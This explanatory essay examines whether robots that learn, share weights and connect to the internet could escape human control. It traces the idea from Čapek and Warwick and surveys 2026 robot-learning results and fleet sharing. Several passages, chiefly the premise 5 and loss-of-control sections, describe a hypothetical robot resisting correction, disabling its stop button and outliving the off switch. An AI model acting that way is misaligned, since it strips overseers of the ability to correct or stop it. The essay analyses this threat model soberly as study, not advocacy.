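# Whether robots that can be taught, copied and connected to the internet could escape human control

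## The argument, its premises and where it came from

The fear that robots might escape human control is at least a century old. One modern version is about household and service robots that learn tasks, share what they learn with other robots over the internet, and help to improve or build their successors. The argument is that these robots could become too capable and too numerous for people to oversee, that is, to see what a robot does, correct it, and stop it. Companies already sell some of the technology the argument describes, but other parts of the argument are forecasts that experts have disagreed about for decades.

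A small experiment on 15 November 1996 already contained several elements of this scenario. A wheeled robot at the University of Reading, in England, passed what it had learned about avoiding obstacles to another at the University at Buffalo, in New York. Goldbaum reported the event for the Buffalo side in *Robot Teachers*. The two robots, Bashful in Reading and Happy in Buffalo, each had three wheels, measured about six inches across and belonged to a group their builders called the Seven Dwarfs. The programmers had given them two rules: it is good to go forward, and it is good to move away from objects. Four ultrasonic sensors measured the distance to nearby objects.

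What Bashful had learned went by radio to a computer in the Reading laboratory, over the internet to a computer in Buffalo, and by radio again to Happy, which stood still while the data arrived. Happy then moved erratically, but soon it was gliding around its cubicle and keeping clear of the cardboard wall. Later it started bumping into the wall, perhaps because the floor was slippery or its wheels were dusty, and moments afterwards it slowed down. The robots also swapped roles as teacher and pupil. Switching a robot off erased everything it had learned from the other.

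The lesson sent across the Atlantic was modest. According to a Reuters story that Blanco-Losada (1996) copied to a mailing list the next day in *Re: the robot scenario*, Bashful passed on how to work out its position relative to other objects from its ultrasound readings. Happy then learned by trial and error on its own microprocessors, so the transfer gave it a head start, but it still had to practise. Because both robots came from the same laboratory and troupe, the experiment left open whether a lesson learned on one kind of body would be useful to another.

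People who took part drew very different conclusions. Mohammed Safiuddin, the Buffalo engineer, told Goldbaum that the robots showed "a very simple form of intelligence", and he looked forward to factory machines that could debug themselves with instructions from elsewhere. Kevin Warwick, the Reading professor of cybernetics whose group had built the robots, told Reuters that people were all right for the next ten years, but that after fifteen or twenty the consequences for mankind could be apocalyptic.

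Warwick made the longer case the following spring in *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997). According to the publisher's description, he was building robots with the brain power of a wasp, expected robots with that of a cat soon, thought human-level robots possible within ten years, and wanted an international treaty against their proliferation. *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), a newspaper essay that accompanied the book, sets out the reasoning more clearly. Warwick argued that people dominate the earth because of their intelligence, since plenty of animals are stronger or faster, and that machines have advantages that will make them more intelligent than people. Networks, he argued, can spread machine decisions over a wide area. A network with no physical means of acting could only take over banking and trade, but one in command of missiles and pilotless aircraft could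 do far more, and might decide to fire before the enemy did.

Warwick also answered the objection that people can always switch a machine off. He argued that a country that switched off its automatic defences in a war would be helpless, and that nobody could switch off the internet because it is too big and people depend on it too much. He said that as people gave the internet more intelligence, they would "ultimately lose control altogether". On another occasion, The Independent reported him as saying that machines would come to copy themselves as living organisms do, and would at some point surpass most people intellectually. In those remarks he allowed fifty years for a computer to match even some human thinking.

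Warwick's nearer dates have passed. No robot of 2007 had anything like human intelligence, and the period he gave Reuters ended in 2016. The missed dates don't refute his reasoning, but they show that the 1996 demonstration was little guide to timing. It supported the claim that what one robot learns can be passed to another. It didn't support the claim about the off switch and, if anything, was evidence against it, because the switch on those robots stopped the machine and erased what it had learned.

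### Before and after Warwick

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, trace the idea of a robot uprising to the Czech writer Karel Čapek. His 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot", from a Czech term for forced labour. Čapek's robots rebel, and it ends badly for the humans. The idea of rebellion therefore entered the culture together with the word, decades before robots could learn or there was a network to connect them to.

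Sharing lessons between robots became an engineering programme. The term "cloud robotics" dates from 2010 and covers robots that keep part of their memory and do part of their computing on remote servers. RoboEarth, a research project with a team at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, built such a system. It included a database and Rapyuta, a computing service that let robots share what they learned and hand difficult calculations to more powerful machines. According to Steadman's *Robots are now capable of learning new skills from each other* (2014), the database held software components, maps, models for recognising objects, and task knowledge such as "action recipes" and ways of handling things. On the day he wrote, the Eindhoven team planned to put four robots in a mock hospital room, where they would download instructions from one another to bring medicine and food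 to a pretend patient.

RoboEarth removed the limitation that had made the Reading robots harmless. A recipe in a shared database remains after the robot that contributed it is switched off. Journalists immediately saw the connection with Čapek. Smithsonian Magazine's *Robots Get Their Own Internet* (2013) reports that New York Magazine raised the worry about an uprising with Heico Sandee, RoboEarth's programme manager. He called it "an important point to be addressed" and gave an assurance that robots would not use Rapyuta for an uprising. The article adds that robots with a shared memory would still do only the tasks that a person had programmed, which is a better reason for calm. That reason weakens as robots learn tasks from examples.

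*We ask the experts*, from the University of Cambridge's Department of Engineering, reports how three of the university's experts or former researchers answered when asked whether robots would take over the world. They disagreed in much the same way people do today. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, worried less about individual robots than about the computer networks on which people increasingly depend, which might come to act like a single brain with goals contrary to human welfare. He wanted robots to remain "idiot savants", excellent at calculation but unable to outwit anyone. Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who studies robots, pointed out that none had ever risen up. She said people see a threat in robots for reasons similar to those that make them see faces in clouds, and that the fear has more to do with how humans regard one another than with the machines.

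Daniel Wolpert, who studies how the brain controls movement, took a position between them. He expected the benefits of robots to outweigh their misuse and thought it "highly ambitious" to expect a machine close to human creative intelligence within fifty years, but he still found it reasonable to worry about robots able to design and produce better robots. His evidence included the claim that no machine could recognise objects or speech as reliably as a person, which was fair at the time but describes the AI systems of 2026 poorly. His observation that no robot had the dexterity of a five-year-old is less dated, since Rachman and colleagues still count mechanical hands among the field's enduring limitations.

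Richardson's point explains why people would have this fear whether or not robots were dangerous, so it does not settle whether they are. Answering that question requires splitting the argument into claims someone could check.

### What passes between robots today

A robot policy is the program, today usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses and is told into movements. The network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that hold what it has learned. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone with access to the file can copy it exactly. Weights differ from what robots shared in the earlier projects because they survive when the power goes off, which the 1996 lesson did not, and because they do not consist of steps that an engineer can read through and approve, as a RoboEarth recipe did.

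Many developers now favour vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a spoken or written instruction ("put the cups in the cupboard") and output a robot's movements. Robots still perform poorly on long tasks with many steps, and El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) describes the industry's attempts to combine these models with world models, which predict how a scene will change.

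Teleoperation means that a person controls a robot from a distance. People use it when the policy cannot do the job, and also to teach the policy, which can learn from recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. A fleet is a group of robots that run the same policy or receive updates from the same operator. The robots in a fleet may be in thousands of buildings and have different owners.

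In November 2026, the Swiss company Embodied AI announced a factory robot, AIR, that combines human teaching with learning shared between robots (Embodied AI, 2026). The company says that a human operator controls AIR at the start of every job. The company records each run and trains its software on the recordings until the robot can do the task alone, typically within a month. The operator stays available for situations the robot has not met before. The company also says, "What one robot learns, the next can use," which is roughly the claim made for the Reading experiment. AIR is still being tested with manufacturers, so the training time and the sharing are both the company's own claims.

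### The five premises

With these terms, the argument that began with Warwick comes to five premises.

1. People can teach robots almost any physical task, and quickly.
2. What one robot learns reaches all the others.
3. A connection to the internet gives robots reach beyond the room they are in and lets them coordinate.
4. Robots can improve and multiply without people.
5. Some of these robots would act against correction, and people could not stop them.

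The conclusion is that people could lose control of robots in the strict sense that AI systems would act outside anyone's control and people would have no clear way to regain it.

Premises 1 to 4 are about what robots could do, and all four could be true of a fleet that stops whenever its operator tells it to. Suppose ten million household robots learn a new chore overnight, share it by morning, order their own spare parts and staff the factory that makes the next model. If each of them stops when told to and accepts whatever new weights its maker installs, people still control the robots, though such a powerful industry may cause serious trouble with jobs, privacy and whoever owns the company. Learning quickly and having many copies don't give a robot a reason to keep going after someone has told it to stop.

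Connected machines already meet modest versions of premises 2 and 3, yet no one concludes that they could escape human control. Steadman compared RoboEarth to Tesla's electric cars, which the company could update by radio, fixing an overheating problem in every car on the road within minutes. A channel that spreads an ability through a fleet can also spread a correction, provided that the machines accept it, which is the issue in premise 5.

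Premise 5 is not enough by itself either. If Happy had malfunctioned in 1996 and kept moving away from any hand that reached for its switch, somebody would still have picked it up, because it weighed 21 ounces and was kept inside a cardboard wall. Resistance to correction becomes more dangerous as the machine can do more, as more machines behave the same way and as their reach grows. Premises 1 to 4 cover those factors, so the argument needs all five.

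Premise 5 contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that some robots would act against correction, which is a claim about behaviour. It does not require them to hate people or be conscious, because a system that pursues a goal may treat interruption as an obstacle to that goal. This is roughly what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton means when he warns about sub-goals. The second is that people could not stop such robots, which is a claim about relative strength. Warwick's essay is much more useful on strength than on behaviour. His off-switch passage describes a machine that has no need to resist because nobody dares to turn it off. Rees's worry about dependence on networks is similar, although he adds the contrary goals that Warwick's passage lacks.

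The other premises are worded strongly ("almost any", "all", "without people"). Weaker versions are much easier to defend but lead to weaker conclusions. Hinton, for instance, has argued that identical digital copies can pool what each of them learns. This supports premise 2 for robots that share a network and a body, but supports it less for a mixed population from rival manufacturers. The argument can survive without part of premise 4, because if people build and buy robots by the hundred million, there will be enough of them without self-reproduction. But people would then still run the factories, the chip plants and the power supply, and could stop the process at any of them.

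### Four things people call losing control

People might say that a care robot that scalds an old man in his bath is "out of control". In everyday use, the phrase covers at least four situations, and premise 5 is about only one of them.

A robot that delivers scalding water may have misjudged the temperature. That is an accident, because the robot's policy was not good enough, nobody wanted the result, and the robot would have stopped if someone had told it to in time. Ordinary errors are enough to cause accidents. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. The remedies are testing, better sensors, and hardware that cannot deliver scalding water.

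Or the robot's owner may have told it to run the bath hot to hurt the bather. This is misuse, and the problem is that the owner has full control. The law already covers people who injure others with a tool. Makers can also design the robot to refuse certain commands, though each refusal takes a little control away from the owner.

In a hijack, an outsider, perhaps in another country, breaks into the robot or the servers behind it and takes control from the owner. The defence is computer security. Wolpert said that computer viruses copy themselves and do real damage, but "the real intelligence is the malicious designer". Similarly, ten thousand robots misbehaving at once would look like an uprising, but could be the work of one person with a stolen password.

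In the remaining case, the system itself resists correction. The robot runs the bath too hot and carries on when the man tells it to stop, or it has already disabled its stop button because being stopped would keep it from finishing the bath. The usual repairs no longer work, because they depend on the robot accepting them. After an accident, the maker corrects the policy and sends out the update, and after a hijack, the maker closes the security hole and restores the old software.

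The four cases can overlap. A faulty set of weights copied to a whole fleet produces the same accident in every house at once, which engineers call common-mode failure. A hijacker could install a policthat afterwards resists everyone, including the hijacker. The dependence that worried Warwick and Rees fits none of the four neatly, because nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has broken in. People can still switch the machines off, but they rely on them too much to do so. The distinction still matters for evidence. A household robot that falls on a child, or a robot vacuum cleaner that a stranger takes over, is a reason to worry about household robots but is not evidence for premise 5.

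### Robots in use at the end of 2026

Most robots today are poor candidates for any of this. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, with over 600,000 installed during the year. Rachman and colleagues describe the majority of deployed robots as single-purpose machines that repeatedly spray-paint cars or assemble circuit boards. More robots are sold for use outside factories, but these are mostly simpler. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (IFR, 2026) reports 2025 sales of 34.2 million consumer robots, chiefly domestic machines for the mass market, and almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. These sales figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole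 industry.

The argument is mainly about general-purpose machines, and the closest thing to a count of them is the number of humanoids, robots with a head, arms and usually legs. Rachman and colleagues give about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Other sources give different figures. CGTN (2026) reported the research firm IDC's total for 2025. Counterpoint Research published its own 2025 total in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and a forecast in *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Its newest figures, from December, are in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) uses data from a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, and The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment,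 but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) includes Bank of America's estimate.

| Who counted | 2025 | 2026 so far | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR (IFR) | about 7,000 | – | – |
| IDC (CGTN) | about 18,000 | – | – |
| Counterpoint (Counterpoint Research, IT之家) | 16,000 | over 38,000 in nine months | over 50,000 (made in August) |
| Smart Analytics Global (WAM) | – | about 19,100 in six months | about 60,000 |
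| Bank of America (The Straits Times) | – | – | 90,000 |

The projection of 82,000 looks high beside Counterpoint's count, because makers would have to ship about 44,000 humanoids in the last quarter to reach it, after shipping some 16,000 in the third. The comparison is rough, because the counters define humanoids differently. The federation's 7,000 are full-size machines, over 140 centimetres tall, for commercial and professional use, excluding consumer and military models. IDC's total includes smaller machines. Of the 5,200 humanoids it credits to AgiBot, the Chinese market leader, only 1,300 were full-size. Unitree, AgiBot's main rival, has complained for months that AgiBot's figures include robots on wheels. Even so, by Counterpoint's count, makers shipped more than twice as many humanoids in the first nine months of 2026 as customers installed in all of 2025.

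Few of these machines do housework or similar tasks. According to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web, 33.6 per cent of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and shows, 27 per cent to research and the production of training data, 12.8 per cent to manufacturing and 4.9 per cent to logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent for the same months, probably because the two firms classify some robots differently, such as those that greet visitors at theme parks. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were doing no productive work, and that carmakers were testing them in ones and tens.

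NEO is a soft-bodied, 30-kilogram humanoid for the home. In April 2026 its maker, 1X (2026), announced the start of full-scale production in California, with the first customer deliveries planned for the same year. The company says it sold its first year's output of over 10,000 robots in five days. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reported in November that buyers should expect NEO to do basic chores alone and a company employee to steer it remotely through the rest, at times the owner has agreed to. These sessions also help train the robot's control policy. In an early press trial, with a person in a virtual-reality headset controlling all its movements, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, took two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher.

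## How quickly robots can be taught

NEO still needs its remote operators to teach it. Premise 1, that people can teach robots almost any physical task quickly, depends on how much teaching a robot needs before it can do a task alone and how often it then succeeds. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that end as intended under stated test conditions.

Developers usually teach robots in two stages. They spend months training one general policy on many tasks, then adapt it to a particular task, which can take days or minutes, or require no further training. Announcements about fast learning mostly describe the second stage.

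### Demonstration, imitation and practice

Most lessons begin with a demonstration. During teleoperation, a computer records the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. The recording fits the robot's body exactly, but it is slow to make. NVIDIA, which supplies the industry's computing hardware, reports on its page *Robotics and Edge AI* that a single good demonstration takes minutes and that AI systems need enormous numbers of them. It adds that companies need experience from wide deployment to make robots reliable, but can't deploy them widely until they are reliable.

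People can produce training data without a robot by doing ordinary work with a pair of simple wearable or handheld grippers that record their movements. The startup Generalist relies heavily on data from wearable devices. It claims to train its general model without any robot data, according to Hernández Dalas (2026) in *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI*.

Imitation training turns the recordings into a policy. A training program feeds the policy what the robot or person sensed at each moment, compares the policy's output with what the demonstrator did next, and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, the technical report on a policy from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, write the aim as

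$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)\right]$$

θ stands for the weights, *o* for recent camera images and joint positions, *C* for the instruction and other context, and *a* for the next stretch of movement. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, on average, across the dataset *D*. For π0.7, each stretch is 50 steps long, which is one second on most of the robots in the tests. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, then predicts again from what it now sees.

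A robot trained by imitation can fail after a small error, because the error may put it in a situation that no recording covers. If the demonstrator never dropped the shirt, for example, the recordings don't show how to pick it up again. Reinforcement learning helps by letting the robot practise. The robot attempts the task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced a method of this kind, used with an earlier model called π*0.6, to raise both success rate and speed. But practice requires a clear definition of success. The developers could write one for making espresso: the grounds are dispensed and tamped, the filter holder is locked in the right place, the coffee is extracted, and the cup is on its saucer and moved to the right. It is much harder to write one for tidying a living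 room.

Simulation lets a robot practice virtually, where it can fail a million times without damaging anything. It is least accurate when objects touch, slip and bend, which happens in most housework. In its August 2026 post *Introducing S1*, Skild AI, a company that develops policies for many kinds of robot, rates the main sources of training data as follows.

| Source of data | Likeness to the working robot | Variety of tasks and scenes | Ease of collecting more |
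|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Handheld grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Video from a person's viewpoint | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

The ratings are the company's own judgement. They explain why most developers now mix sources.

### π0.7 and the air fryer

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion weights. It is built on Gemma 3, an open Google model that handles images and text. The company trained π0.7 on demonstrations from many robots in laboratories and homes, corrections people made while a policy was running, public robot datasets, video filmed from a person's viewpoint, and images and text from the web. The training data also included successful and failed attempts by the company's earlier policies.

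Training a policy on failed attempts would normally teach it to fail. The developers therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions always specify a quality of 5 and no mistakes. In one experiment, Ai and colleagues trained versions of the policy on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of their laundry data and on all of it. With the labels, performance kept improving as they added data, even though its average quality fell, whereas more data could make the policy worse without them.

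On familiar tasks, the single policy roughly matched specialist policies that the company had trained for espresso, laundry and box building. Success rates were often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks, but between 60 and 80 per cent on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot.

The best-known unfamiliar task was cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. According to Physical Intelligence's post about the model, *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task when it had just the instruction. It did much better when a person talked it through the task with commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". After several coached sessions, the developers used the spoken commands to train a second, higher-level policy that issued the commands in place of the person, and the robot could then do the task by itself. Ai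 and colleagues taught the robot five tasks this way, without having to teleoperate it through any of them, and it did them alone about as well as it had with a coach.

Coaching is an advance because far more people can explain how to use an air fryer than can steer two robot arms. But it works by putting movements the robot can already make into a new order, so telling a robot to grip the fryer's basket won't help if it can't already do that.

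How new the task was to π0.7 is disputed. The company searched its data and found two episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with material from DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different robot arm. It described these as quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the arm in the DROID clip opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is close to loading a sweet potato. People have had the same argument for years about language models, whose training text sometimes contains the questions later used to test them.

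Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, said it is very hard to track down where the model's knowledge comes from (*Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, BusinessGhana's copy of a TechCrunch article). Ai and colleagues accept that they can't say definitively which tasks are unseen in a dataset this large. They argue that this kind of generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that the practical benefit is similar whether or not a task is unseen.

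That answer is enough for someone who only wants the task done, but the difference matters for premise 1. If a policy can combine skills from very different tasks, the number of things people can teach it will grow much faster than the data. If it needs training data from a similar task for each new one, somebody still has to record that data. In another of the experiments, removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. This doesn't settle the question, because varied data could help either by giving the policy more skills to combine or by being more likely to include something close to the test.

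### From an hour of data to one demonstration

Generalist has concentrated on getting simple tasks right nearly every time. The company trained its April 2026 model from scratch on half a million hours of real-world data, according to *GEN-1*, the post that introduced it. Machine Heart's *Generalist's GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning* reports that success rates on several tasks, including folding T-shirts and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, rose from an average of 64 per cent with the previous model, GEN-0, to 99 per cent with GEN-1. The time to fold a box fell from 34 seconds to 12.

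These are Generalist's own figures. longform.social gives the new rate as "up to" 99 per cent on some tasks, so the comparison may be between an average and the best results. It also reports that GEN-1 needs roughly an hour of robot data for each task, in addition to its general training. The company says the model does not solve all tasks.

Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a task after one demonstration, with no change to its weights. A person records 3 to 12 seconds of movement and puts the recording into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot tries the task immediately. Researchers call this in-context learning, and chatbots do something similar when a user includes an example in a question. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports an average success rate of 59 per cent on ten short tasks. Ten small updates to the weights,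 using five minutes of data per task, raised the average to 83 per cent. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the announcement came without independent validation.

Those ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15 per cent. The final lesson took only seconds because GEN-1.5 had already been in general training for more than eight months. Generalist describes the lesson as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows", which is probably the most accurate description of fast robot learning in 2026.

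Skild AI's S1 can be taught a task up to ten minutes long with a video of a person doing it. One evening, soil, a pot, a watering can and a plant arrived at the company's office at 8:54. Staff began recording at 9:16, and the robot began potting the plant on its own at 9:27. In a controlled comparison on tasks missing from the training data, S1's approach succeeded on 66 per cent of steps, compared with 9 per cent for a policy given language instructions.

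The 66 per cent is the success rate for each step, and people intervened after failures so that the company could grade the remaining steps. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, a robot would complete ten steps in a row without a failure less than 2 per cent of the time. S1 often tries again after a mistake, so it may finish more tasks than that, but Mossalgue, in *Skild's S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video*, is right to call reliable completion uncertain. Slower teaching still gave better results in Skild AI's own tests, where a comparable policy needed about 380 demonstrations to match S1's result from one video but reached 86 per cent with 2,000.

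The company also varied the scene. S1 coped when the company moved objects by up to 30 centimetres or replaced them with similar ones, but it did markedly worse when a new layout forced it to use the other arm for half the movements. Changes like that would happen all the time in a household.

Skild AI argues that rival demonstrations of in-context learning, including Generalist's, mostly involve short tasks or tasks already present in the training data. It says its own data contain nothing like S1's pancake flip. Deepak Pathak, its chief executive, told The Robot Report that staff had searched "millions of hours" of data and found no example of flipping. Outsiders would struggle to check this because Skild AI gathers its data in-house. The Decoder could examine the air-fryer claim only because one of the relevant clips was in a public dataset.

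### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known number on the sceptical side is the 100,000-year "data gap" described by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who is also affiliated with the company Ambi Robotics. His 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, starts from the success of models trained on internet-scale data. Robots have no comparable body of data, and Goldberg expects them to gain physical skills more slowly than chatbots gained fluency.

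Goldberg explains the figure in the abstract of his talk at NYU. He converts the words and images used to train large vision-language models into time and gets on the order of 100,000 years. In *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, Van der Hoeven describes it as the time a person would need to read the text. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years.

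GEN-1's 500,000 hours are about 57 years, or roughly 1/1,750 of 100,000 years. A million hours is about 114 years, so Pathak's "millions of hours" would be several times more than GEN-1's total but still hundreds of times short of 100,000 years, unless he meant very many millions.

The ratio is only a rough guide, however, because an hour of handling objects produces video and a continuous stream of movements, which is far more raw data than an hour's worth of text. Much of that data is repetitive, and the thousandth hour of folding T-shirts adds little. Some robot policies also benefit from part of the 100,000 years. π0.7 began as a model that had already learned from the web's images and text, so it had some information about air fryers before it was trained on any robot data. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data to clean a house as a chatbot needs to write about one. People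 learn housework in much less than 57 years, which suggests that the amount of data isn't the only problem.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the main problem is the kind of data used to train robots. His 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and that video records nothing they sense. It describes an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson in which a person strikes a match in a few seconds, then takes about four times as long with numbed fingertips, although she can see as well as before. If Brooks is right, companies that train robots on video will lack the touch information people use to handle things, however much video they collect. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) also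 discusses friction and touch among the reasons that physical work is harder to learn than text.

Later results weaken this argument for some tasks. All the robot arms in π0.7's tests have simple two-jaw grippers, yet they can fold laundry, peel vegetables and make espresso. So a robot can do a good deal of useful work without a humanlike hand. Brooks's objection remains strong for jobs where a person relies on touch, such as fastening a small button or helping someone out of a bath.

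Generalist's *Beyond World Models* argues that the shortage of robot data won't last, citing the company's own half a million hours as evidence. Developers can also use simulation and video of people, neither of which requires a robot. GEN-1.5 could follow a demonstration recorded entirely in simulation, although its general training included no simulated data. But Skild AI rates simulation low on variety and human video low on resemblance to the robot. These sources can multiply the hours of training data, but the average hour will probably teach the robot less.

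Goldberg doesn't think the gap is permanent either. He favours using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for commercial work, then collecting data while they do it. Ten thousand robots, roughly 1X's first-year output, would need 30 years to record 100,000 years of experience if each worked eight hours a day, while a million would need less than four months. The quickest way to close the gap may therefore be to sell a lot of robots, which brings back NVIDIA's trap, because customers have to want the robots before they are very good.

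### Why 99 per cent can be too low

A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day with a 99 per cent success rate makes 100 mistakes a day, as Rachman and colleagues calculated. To make only one mistake a day, it would need a success rate of 99.99 per cent, and to make one a month, about 99.9997 per cent. Generalist itself told The Robot Report that some tasks need a success rate above 99 per cent to be useful in real settings.

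A success rate means different things for a movement, a step and a whole task. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure at any step ruins the result, the chance of finishing is *p* to the power *n*. At 99 per cent per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. To finish that task 99 per cent of the time, the robot needs about 99.98 per cent per step. Recovering from mistakes improves these odds, which is one reason developers care so much about practice and recordings of mistakes.

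High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. Generalist has shown GEN-1 folding T-shirts 86 times in a row without intervention, servicing robot vacuums more than 200 times and packing blocks more than 1,800 times. A standard statistical rule holds that after *n* attempts with no failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For the T-shirts that limit is about 3.5 per cent, and for the blocks about 0.17 per cent. Showing that the robot fails to fold a shirt less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and the result would hold only for similar shirts on a similar table.

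These calculations don't account for how serious a mistake is. A robot that drops one sock in ten is still useful for laundry, but one that drops one pan of hot oil in ten is too dangerous to use.

### Work in unfamiliar homes

Every home has its own furniture, cupboards and clutter, but most of the impressive rates come from places the developers arranged. Physical Intelligence did test π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot had to follow 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items away or cleaning up a spill, and π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. This is good evidence that the policy can work in an unfamiliar room. But the company ran these tests itself, and following six instructions in a row is much less demanding than doing a month of housework with nobody from the company watching.

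None of the results for π0.7, GEN-1, GEN-1.5 or S1 comes from an independent test in people's homes. Outsiders did try the home robot NEO in a press trial, but a person controlled its every movement, so the trial tested the hardware and the operator rather than how well the policy had learned.

SMARTmania reported in November 2026 that NEO does basic chores alone and a remote employee handles the rest. This is a better guide to the state of the technology. The report divides the work by type of chore, so it can't be used to calculate the share of working hours NEO spends operating alone. But the company still sells its robot together with a remote worker, even though it has every reason to advertise autonomy.

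Developers of the policies also expect teaching to continue after delivery. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload their own data and fine-tune its models for their own robots. Skild AI writes that the usual method takes tens to hundreds of hours of data from the conditions in which the robot will work to produce a robust policy for even a moderately complex task. S1 is meant to avoid this, but its success rate of 66 per cent per step is too low for a household to rely on.

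"Learns fast" fairly describes a robot that picks up a variation on skills it already has, such as opening a new kind of jar, from a few seconds of demonstration or a few minutes of coaching. Reliable work in an unfamiliar home still takes many hours of data and often a person on call. Premise 1 is therefore true of a growing range of tasks if a rough first attempt counts as learning, but of far fewer if the robot has to get them right every day.

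## Whether what one robot learns can be passed to all

In 1996, a robot in Buffalo got a head start from what another robot of the same make had learned in Reading. Premise 2 is the much stronger claim that what one robot learns reaches all the others. People use "sharing" for three different operations. A company can copy finished weights from one robot to another, which is fast and easy. It can pool the experience of many robots to train one shared policy (fleet learning), which works but still takes a lot of human labour. Or it can try to transfer a skill to a robot with a different body (cross-embodiment transfer), which is unreliable.

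### Copying finished weights

A policy is a file that any robot of the same model can load, whereas each person has to be taught a skill from the beginning. At two bytes per weight, a policy with 5 billion weights, about the size of π0.7, takes up roughly 10 gigabytes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second could download that in under 15 minutes. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how long new policies took to reach a fleet of 16 robots from the Chinese maker AgiBot. Half the time, a robot had loaded a new policy within 38 seconds of its release, and 99 per cent of the time within 55 seconds.

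Two robots of the same model can perform differently even with identical weights, because their motors, cameras and calibration differ slightly. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded a day on which 96 AgiBot robots practised the same task with successive versions of one shared policy. Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 mostly failed. For this reason, Yu and colleagues tested their policies only on robots that had taken no part in the training.

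### Hinton's average and Goldberg's 10,000 hours

Pooling matters more to the argument than copying, because it would let a fleet learn faster than any single robot could. Geoffrey Hinton's case for it starts from a difference between brains and digital computers. No two brains have the same wiring, so people can't hand over the strengths of their nerve connections and have to explain themselves in words, which carry far less information. Digital copies of a network do have the same wiring. Thousands of copies can each study something different, work out how their weights should change, and average the changes, so that every copy benefits from what all of them studied. If *N* copies start from the same weights *w*, and copy *i* arrives at a change Δ*w*ᵢ, the update is

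$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta w_i$$

Suppose three robots use the same neural network, and one of its weights is 0.50. Training on each robot's morning of work would change that weight by +0.06, +0.02 and −0.02 respectively. The average change is +0.02, so all three robots continue with a weight of 0.52. The training program does this for every weight in the network.

The copies have to average their changes often, because two networks that train separately for a long time can end up storing the same skill in different weights, and the average of the two may not have the skill. Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one robot in 10,000 comes across a childproof latch, its proposed change is divided by 10,000 before the others receive it. By itself, Hinton's mechanism is much better at passing on what many robots are learning than what one robot discovers.

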